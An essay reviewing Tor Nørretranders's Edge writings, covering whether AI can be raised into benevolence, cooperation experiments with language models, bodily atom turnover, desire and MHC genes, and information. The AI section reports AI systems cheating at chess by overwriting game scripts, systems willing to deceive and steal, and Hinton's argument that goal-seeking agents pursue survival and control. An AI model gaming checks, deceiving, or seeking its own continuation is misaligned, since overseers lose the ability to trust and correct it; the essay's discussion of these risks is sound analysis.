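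In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people exchange messages and then play the prisoner's dilemma with each other or with three kinds of language-model agents. The selfish agents mostly defected, and people cooperated with them least. The cooperative agents kept every promise, and people rated them more trustworthy than humans but cooperated with them less. Only the "fair" agents, which weighed their own interest slightly above the common one and occasionally broke a promise, got as much cooperation as human partners. If machines do turn out to be benevolent, some people will exploit them.

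### Can a machine respond to love?

"Love" depends on an analogy between a machine and a child, but the outcome of an upbringing also depends on what the child is born with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this objection in an earlier essay, *Detached Lever Fallacy* (Read the Sequences). Its title comes from a science-fiction story in which a captain pries a control lever off an alien ship, carries it to his own and finds that it still works. Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to raise a kind AI in a loving family are also taking a lever without the machinery it controls. The lever is parents' affection, and the machinery is what natural selection built into the child, which is easy to overlook because every child has it.

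He supports this with a point from biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has thick fur, because it must also sense the cold and connect that sense to its fur. Similarly, a mind that becomes kind when others treat it kindly is more complicated than a mind that is simply kind. Anyone who knew how to build the more complicated mind could more easily build the simpler one. Love would not change a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, just as college would not educate a lizard.

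An example in *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky's (2015) answer to the same Edge question, is relevant to upbringing, though he does not discuss it. Suppose people train an AI by showing it happy, smiling humans as examples of what is good. At first it makes people smile, and the method seems to work. Once it is clever enough, it fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces, because it had learned to value smiles. More intelligence would not correct the mistake, since knowing how the world is does not determine what to want.

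By ignoring Hawking's warning, Nørretranders also leaves out the possibility that trial and error won't work with machines smarter than people. It works in a kindergarten because the pupils are small and the adults can clear up after them. Yudkowsky thinks people may have to get the first smarter-than-human machine right on the first attempt. If so, its good behaviour while it is weak would be poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong.

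Nørretranders also holds that unselfishness brings greater benefits in the long run, which is another possible route to benevolence. Game theory can show when this is true. Suppose two players each earn 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the victim 0. If one player defects, the other defects in every later round. After each round, the game continues with probability p. Cooperating throughout earns an average total of 3/(1 − p) points. Defecting from the start earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation earns more when p is above one half.

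The calculation works because the victim can retaliate. A machine far stronger than people, with little to gain from them, would have no such reason to cooperate. *niceness is unnatural*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that kindness was only one of many possible ways to get the benefits it gave our ancestors, so a machine could get them without being kind.

### What a model inherits from human writing

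The best reply to Yudkowsky is that today's language models first learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, and their makers train them to behave in particular ways only afterwards. That first stage might give the models some of what a child gets from evolution, which the later training could build on. Another contributor to the 2015 round on Edge saw reason for optimism here, because books and films record both what people do and what they think of it. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that training on human text lets models grasp ideas such as trust and fairness.

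Experiments suggest that the inheritance is real but patchy. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports on a game in which one player sends points to another, who may send some back. In a single round, people and three language models all sent about half of their points as first player. They differed in how they repaid such trust, and the differences grew over repeated rounds, where lasting trust could develop. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies also differ in how they cooperate. The companies train on much the same human writing, so later training presumably accounts for some of this difference.

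Human writing also contains as much cruelty as kindness, and a system that predicts it well must be able to produce both. Earlier studies cited in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that models reproduce both human cooperation and defection. Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing and wanting still applies, because a model can describe fairness perfectly without being fair. But the reply shows that a language model isn't the blank machine he had in mind. This makes benevolence possible, whereas Nørretranders expected it as a matter of course.

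### Children, mothers and machines

The idea of a childlike machine is much older than "Love". Wladawsky-Berger (2021) quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who notes that Alan Turing proposed it in the same 1950 paper as his test of machine intelligence. Turing listed three things that shape an adult mind: its state at birth, its education and its other experience. Nørretranders writes a good deal about education and other experience but hardly anything about the mind's state at birth.

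Gopnik (2015), in *Can Machines Ever Be As Smart As Three-Year-Olds?*, also answered Brockman's question by looking at children, but wrote about how they learn rather than who looks after them. A baby can recognise a cat after seeing a few, while the computers of 2015 needed huge collections of pictures that people had labelled. Computers had become good at testing hypotheses against data, but children could also invent hypotheses worth testing, by a mixture of "rationality and irrationality" that nobody understood. This partly supports Nørretranders's word "illogical". But Gopnik considers the irrational part useful because children combine it with a knack for finding the right strange idea, and her account does not imply that they are benevolent.

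In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks led to modern AI, brought love back into the discussion with the roles reversed. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his argument that any intelligent agent with goals will find it useful to stay alive and gain control, so people cannot expect to dominate machines much cleverer than themselves. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts".

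In "Love", people are the parents and a machine needs their care in order to learn, whereas Hinton sees people as the babies, who need the machine's care in order to survive. He also asks for an instinct, the inner machinery that Yudkowsky accused others of forgetting. Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports that Hinton admits he is unclear about the technical means of building it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that his proposal was "the wrong way to frame it". TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes Hinton as still arguing that people need AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because "you can't fire your mother".

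### Wild machines in practice

Nørretranders was right that machines would learn from examples and by trial and error, rather than depend on rules programmers wrote by hand. His word "illogical" was less accurate. As Gopnik remarked in the same Edge round, people had expected chess and proving theorems to be hardest for computers, but both turned out to be easy, while recognising an object or picking it up was much harder. A machine that learns from experience may reach an idea by something like intuition, as mathematicians do, and still set it out as a strict proof.

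AI systems have not become benevolent on their own either. Rogelberg mentions a study from March 2025 in which AI systems cheated at chess by overwriting the game's scripts or using another chess program to choose their moves. Egan mentions other systems that year that were willing to deceive, cheat and steal to reach their goals. Nørretranders relies on experience to correct the learner, as when a child learns from banging its head on a table, but a learner that gets away with cheating learns only that cheating works.

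The companies that build these systems have not chosen to make them wild. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, the models should follow developers' and users' instructions within limits that OpenAI sets. A machine that acted from its own will would fall short of this standard whenever its wishes differed from its user's.

Nørretranders later described tamer machines in "We are waking up", an essay on humanity's relation to nature for the catalogue of an exhibition at the ARoS art museum in Aarhus. He argues that since farming began ten thousand years ago, people have falsely believed that the world is hostile and that they must control it. He wants them to trust it instead, and to live on sunlight, wind, rain and wild food. Robots appear once, in a list of good things to come, "helping us because we ask them to". That is closer to OpenAI's rules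 than to the wild machines of "Love", although a request can be refused, and he does not say whether the robots may refuse.

The two essays also differ on human likeness. In "Love", the thinking machine is benevolent because people created it in their own image, whereas in the catalogue essay the wish to create everything "in our own image" is part of the nightmare from which people are waking.

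## What do the other Edge essays say about mind, body and technology?

In 2008 Brockman asked Edge contributors what they had changed their minds about. Nørretranders answered in *Permanent Reincarnation* that he used to think of the body as hardware, with his mind and behaviour running on it as software. He now thinks of the body itself mainly as software, because matter keeps flowing through it. Unlike a table, which lasts because its atoms stay where they are, a river or a flame lasts only while new matter arrives.

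His main evidence is that the body replaces 98 percent of its atoms every year. Water stays for about two weeks, he writes, and the atoms in bone for a few months. A person takes in 1.5 tonnes of food, drink and oxygen a year, or about 4 kilograms a day, and all of it "has to learn to be you". He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's 1955 remark that last week's potatoes can now remember what was going on in someone's mind a year ago. Feynman was referring to an experiment on rats, whose brains lost half of their radioactive phosphorus in two weeks.

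### How much of a body stays

An adult contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. If each one had the same 2 percent chance of still being there a year later, the number left after t years would be

7 × 10²⁷ × 0.02ᵗ.

That leaves about 70 billion of the baby's atoms after ten years and 0.09 after seventeen, so a seventeen-year-old would probably have none of them.

But atoms leave different tissues at very different rates. Water accounts for about 60 percent of the body's atoms, and nearly all of it is replaced within months. Fat is replaced more slowly, and in 2011 Peter Arner, Kirsty Spalding and colleagues found that the fat molecules in human fat cells are on average 1.6 years old. Someone with 12 kilograms of stored fat has about a fifth of their atoms in it, and at that rate roughly half of those would still be there a year later. That alone would leave about a tenth of the body's atoms unreplaced,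 so 98 percent looks too high. Nørretranders is also wrong about bone, because adults renew only about a tenth of the skeleton each year.

Some atoms hardly move at all, and nuclear weapons gave biologists a way to find them. Tests in the 1950s and early 1960s nearly doubled the amount of radioactive carbon-14 in the air, and after the test ban of 1963 it fell again year by year. Plants absorbed it, people ate the plants, and dividing cells built the carbon into new DNA. A cell that never divides again keeps that DNA, so its carbon-14 shows when the cell formed. Spalding, Jonas Frisén and colleagues used this method in 2005 on nerve cells from the visual part of the human cortex, and found them to be as old as the person. (The hippocampus, which helps to form memories, seems to be an exception: the same group reported in 2013 that it adds some new nerve cells in adulthood.)

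Teeth and eyes also keep their atoms. Spalding's group could estimate a person's year of birth to within about 1.6 years from tooth enamel, which the body forms in childhood and never renews. In 2008, the year of Nørretranders's essay, Niels Lynnerup and other Danish researchers dated proteins at the centre of the eye's lens to around the time of birth.

The brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, each with some 6.5 trillionths of a gram of DNA. In total, this DNA contains about 0.2 grams of carbon, or 10²² atoms, most of which have been in place since before birth or since infancy. The formula predicts that none would remain. But these atoms are only one in 700,000 of the body's total, so Nørretranders's statement that "almost" no atom stays from cradle to grave is fair as a claim about proportions.

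The old DNA also doesn't support the idea that memories last because their atoms do. Neuroscientists generally think that memories depend on the connections between nerve cells, where many proteins last only days or weeks. Francis Crick, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, asked in 1984 how a memory could outlive its molecules. Suppose a protein has two identical halves, and the cell stores something by attaching a chemical tag to both. When one half wears out, its replacement arrives without a tag. An enzyme that tags a half only if the other half is already tagged will restore the pair and leave untagged pairs alone. Both halves can be replaced this way, as long as they aren't replaced at the same time. New atoms would then "learn" from the old ones, much as Nørretranders imagined.

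### Could the pattern move to a machine?

Nørretranders compares himself to the music he danced to as a teenager, which has moved from vinyl to tape to CD to portable player. The music can change carriers but is lost without one, a point he credits to Landauer. The comparison seems to suggest that a mind could move to a computer, since people can dance to a digital file or a vinyl record even though the two have no material in common.

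He doesn't draw that conclusion, and he never mentions computers as carriers of a mind. He also says "There has to be material continuity", a condition that recorded music doesn't have to meet. A factory can press a whole record at once from fresh vinyl, while a living body replaces its matter gradually and keeps working throughout. He uses the condition to distinguish his idea from religious reincarnation, in which a soul waits without a body until it finds a new one.

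The turnover of atoms gives weaker support to the idea that a computer could think than the comparison with music does. When a carbon atom leaves the brain, another replaces it and forms the same bonds. This shows that a brain doesn't need particular carbon atoms, but not that it could do without carbon. A flame also replaces its gas continuously, but it needs something that burns, and a simulated flame heats nothing. People who think minds could run on computers reply that thinking is more like arithmetic, since a simulated sum gives a real answer. Nørretranders uses both the flame and the music as comparisons, although the music supports the idea of a thinking computer and the flame counts against it.

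His condition would at least distinguish two ways of making the move. In 1988 Moravec, whose ranking of animals and computers Nørretranders used in "Love", imagined a surgeon replacing a patient's brain with electronics piece by piece while the patient stays awake. That might count as continuous, but scanning the brain and building a copy elsewhere would not, and the original person might still be alive afterwards. In the closing round of the Edge series, *What Is the Last Question?* (2018), the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran asked why we should prize an original object over a perfect replica. "Permanent Reincarnation" suggests that, for a person, the reason is that only the original has an unbroken flow of matter behind it. Nørretranders doesn't explain why that should matter to someone whose memories are all intact.

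### Does desire know best?

In 2013 Brockman asked what people should worry about. Nørretranders answered with "The Loss of Lust", which describes sexual desire as a store of inherited knowledge. He argues that the features people enjoy looking at in one another signal fertility, good genes and a compatible immune system. Screening eggs, sperm, embryos and partners would interfere with this "evolved expertise in survivability", and mistakes would matter more as people have fewer children. He also expects culture to suffer, because he thinks people do much of their best work in science and art to attract mates.

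The claim about immune systems is the easiest to test. In 1995 Claus Wedekind and colleagues asked women to smell T-shirts that men had slept in for two nights. The women tended to prefer the shirts of men whose MHC genes, which help the body recognise germs, differed from the women's own. Women on the contraceptive pill tended to prefer the shirts of men with similar MHC genes. A child whose parents have different MHC genes would inherit a wider range of them, which might protect it against more diseases.

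Later research has not supported this, and suggests that desire is at best an unreliable guide to immune compatibility. In 2017 Jamie Winternitz and colleagues combined 30 studies of humans and other primates and found no general tendency to choose mates with different MHC genes; the correlation was 0.04. But they found a weak human preference for partners whose own MHC genes were varied. The correlation for this preference was 0.15 in primates as a whole, which would account for about 2 percent of the differences in choice. In 2020 Jan Havlíček, Winternitz and Craig Roberts pooled studies of body odour, actual couples and satisfaction with relationships, and again found no significant effect of MHC similarity.

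Even a real preference could be a bad guide. Natural selection favoured a taste for sugar when sugar was scarce, and it favoured whatever left more descendants, whether or not they were healthy or happy. Laboratory tests can also find risks that people can't sense in a partner. Two healthy carriers of Tay–Sachs disease, which usually kills in early childhood, can't see or smell the risk in each other, although each of their children has a one in four chance of having the disease. Carrier testing has cut the number of cases among Ashkenazi Jews in North America by more than 90 percent. And a couple who fell for each other and then test their embryos have already followed their desire in choosing a partner. The test lets them choose among their own possible children, which people could never do by following desire.

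A better reason to be careful with embryo selection is that geneticists don't know everything genes do. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, though two copies cause a serious disease, and selecting embryos against other genes might remove benefits that nobody has noticed. This argument has little to do with lust, because the sickle-cell gene spread by helping its carriers survive malaria, not by making them more attractive.

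Nørretranders also credits the "biological cleverness" of couples with slowing population growth. Birth rates fell as more children survived, more girls went to school and couples gained reliable contraception. The trend he admires therefore came partly from separating lust from reproduction, which contraception makes possible.

### Too little information

Near the end of the interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Nørretranders argues that people in the information society have too little information, although they think they have too much. Describing a wilderness would take an enormous amount of information, describing a cornfield much less, and describing an asphalt road less still. People evolved in the wilderness but now live mostly among fields and roads. He thinks they turn to their phones to make up for the missing information but don't find much satisfaction there.

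But a screen can supply plenty of bits, by the figures Nørretranders helped to popularise. Sight and hearing provide about nine tenths of what the senses send to the brain, and a film can occupy both. Nor does the amount of information explain why people long for a forest, since random static would take even more information to describe. "Depth" had already made this point with its example of a heap of litter.

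The interview itself contains a counterexample. Nørretranders prefers a spare Hemingway story to a fast film with music, because the reader has to build most of the story, while the film leaves the viewer little to add. The story has far fewer bits than the film, but he also prefers the wilderness to the road, and the wilderness has far more bits. Both the story and the wilderness seem to leave a person something to discover. He comes close to saying so when he recommends more "otherness", meaning things that people have not planned and cannot foresee, including other people.

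Some evidence supports the preference for nature but doesn't settle the reason for it. In 1984 Roger Ulrich compared 23 matched pairs of patients recovering from gallbladder surgery in a Pennsylvania hospital. Those whose window looked out on trees went home after 8.0 days on average, compared with 8.7 days for those who faced a brick wall. A bare wall fits Nørretranders's idea of an environment without information, and Ulrich thought a lively street might do bored patients more good than trees. But in 2008 Marc Berman, John Jonides and Stephen Kaplan found that students did better on a memory test after walking through an arboretum than through the centre of Ann Arbor, Michigan. They attributed this to the city's constant demands on attention, which is nearly the complaint Nørretranders rejects.

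### Mirrors and the wish to control

When asked in 1999 to name the most important invention of the past two thousand years, Nørretranders chose the mirror. He writes in *The Mirror* that people had always been able to see themselves in lakes and polished metal, but household mirrors made it a daily habit from the Renaissance on, just as manners for eating and dressing were spreading. People began to look at themselves through the eyes of others instead of the eyes of God. He attributes much modern unhappiness to people treating their reflection as more real than their view from within, and supervising themselves when they could simply act. He had made the same complaint about the I in *The User Illusion*.

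This historical argument is weak, because printing, cities and royal courts were spreading manners at the same time, and Augustine was examining his own mind in detail around the year 400. It is also hard to reconcile with Jaynes, who put the beginning of self-awareness some two thousand years before the Renaissance, unless the mirror only changed a habit people already had. The essay ends with the first pictures of the Earth from the Moon, which Nørretranders treats as a mirror for the whole planet. He used them again in "Love".

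Two other answers are mostly about society, but both claim that people misjudge their own interests. In *Social Relativity* (2006), Nørretranders argues that being richer than one's neighbours feels good but that inequality damages everyone's health, including that of the rich. In *Altruism* (2014), he calls selfishness and altruism "shadows or even illusions", because people are so closely connected that helping others makes the helper feel better too. But as the philosopher Joseph Butler argued in 1726, helping gives pleasure only to someone who already cares about the other person, so the pleasure can't explain the caring. People's interests also sometimes conflict, as when two patients need the same kidney.

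"Nørretranders' Law of Understanding Novelty", in *What's Your Law?* (2004), is that new ideas are hard to accept for emotional reasons, since good ones are simple. In "Permanent Reincarnation", he similarly suggests that the turnover of atoms isn't more famous because it sounds a little like spiritualism. The law has some truth in it, but it is too convenient for anyone with a new idea, because bad ideas are hard to accept as well.

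His preference for process over product extends to design. *Author Archives*, a page of posts on his website, includes a tribute to Jacob Jensen, who designed the look of Bang & Olufsen's hi-fi equipment. Nørretranders attributes the plain surfaces to a long investigation of what information the user and the machine needed from each other. The design is another example of the user illusion, and its depth comes from the work the designer discarded. An exhibition he curated on the architects Lundgaard & Tranberg likewise presented buildings as settings for currents of light, energy and people.

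Nørretranders returned to the same subject in the questions he put to others. In Edge's 1998 round, he asked how much of our experience we can share with other people, which is the problem of exformation. In 2018 he asked, "What is the flow of information through human beings?" In the interview, he describes *The User Illusion* in almost the same words.

Nørretranders advises trusting what nobody consciously controls, whether the body, desire or wild nature. Trust works well for a trained footballer, who sees at once whether a pass has gone wrong, but there is no such assurance with nature. In the hunter-gatherer societies for which researchers have figures, close to half of all children died before adulthood, although Nørretranders writes in the catalogue essay "We are waking up" that "the world is kind" and that hunter-gatherers lived on its plenty.
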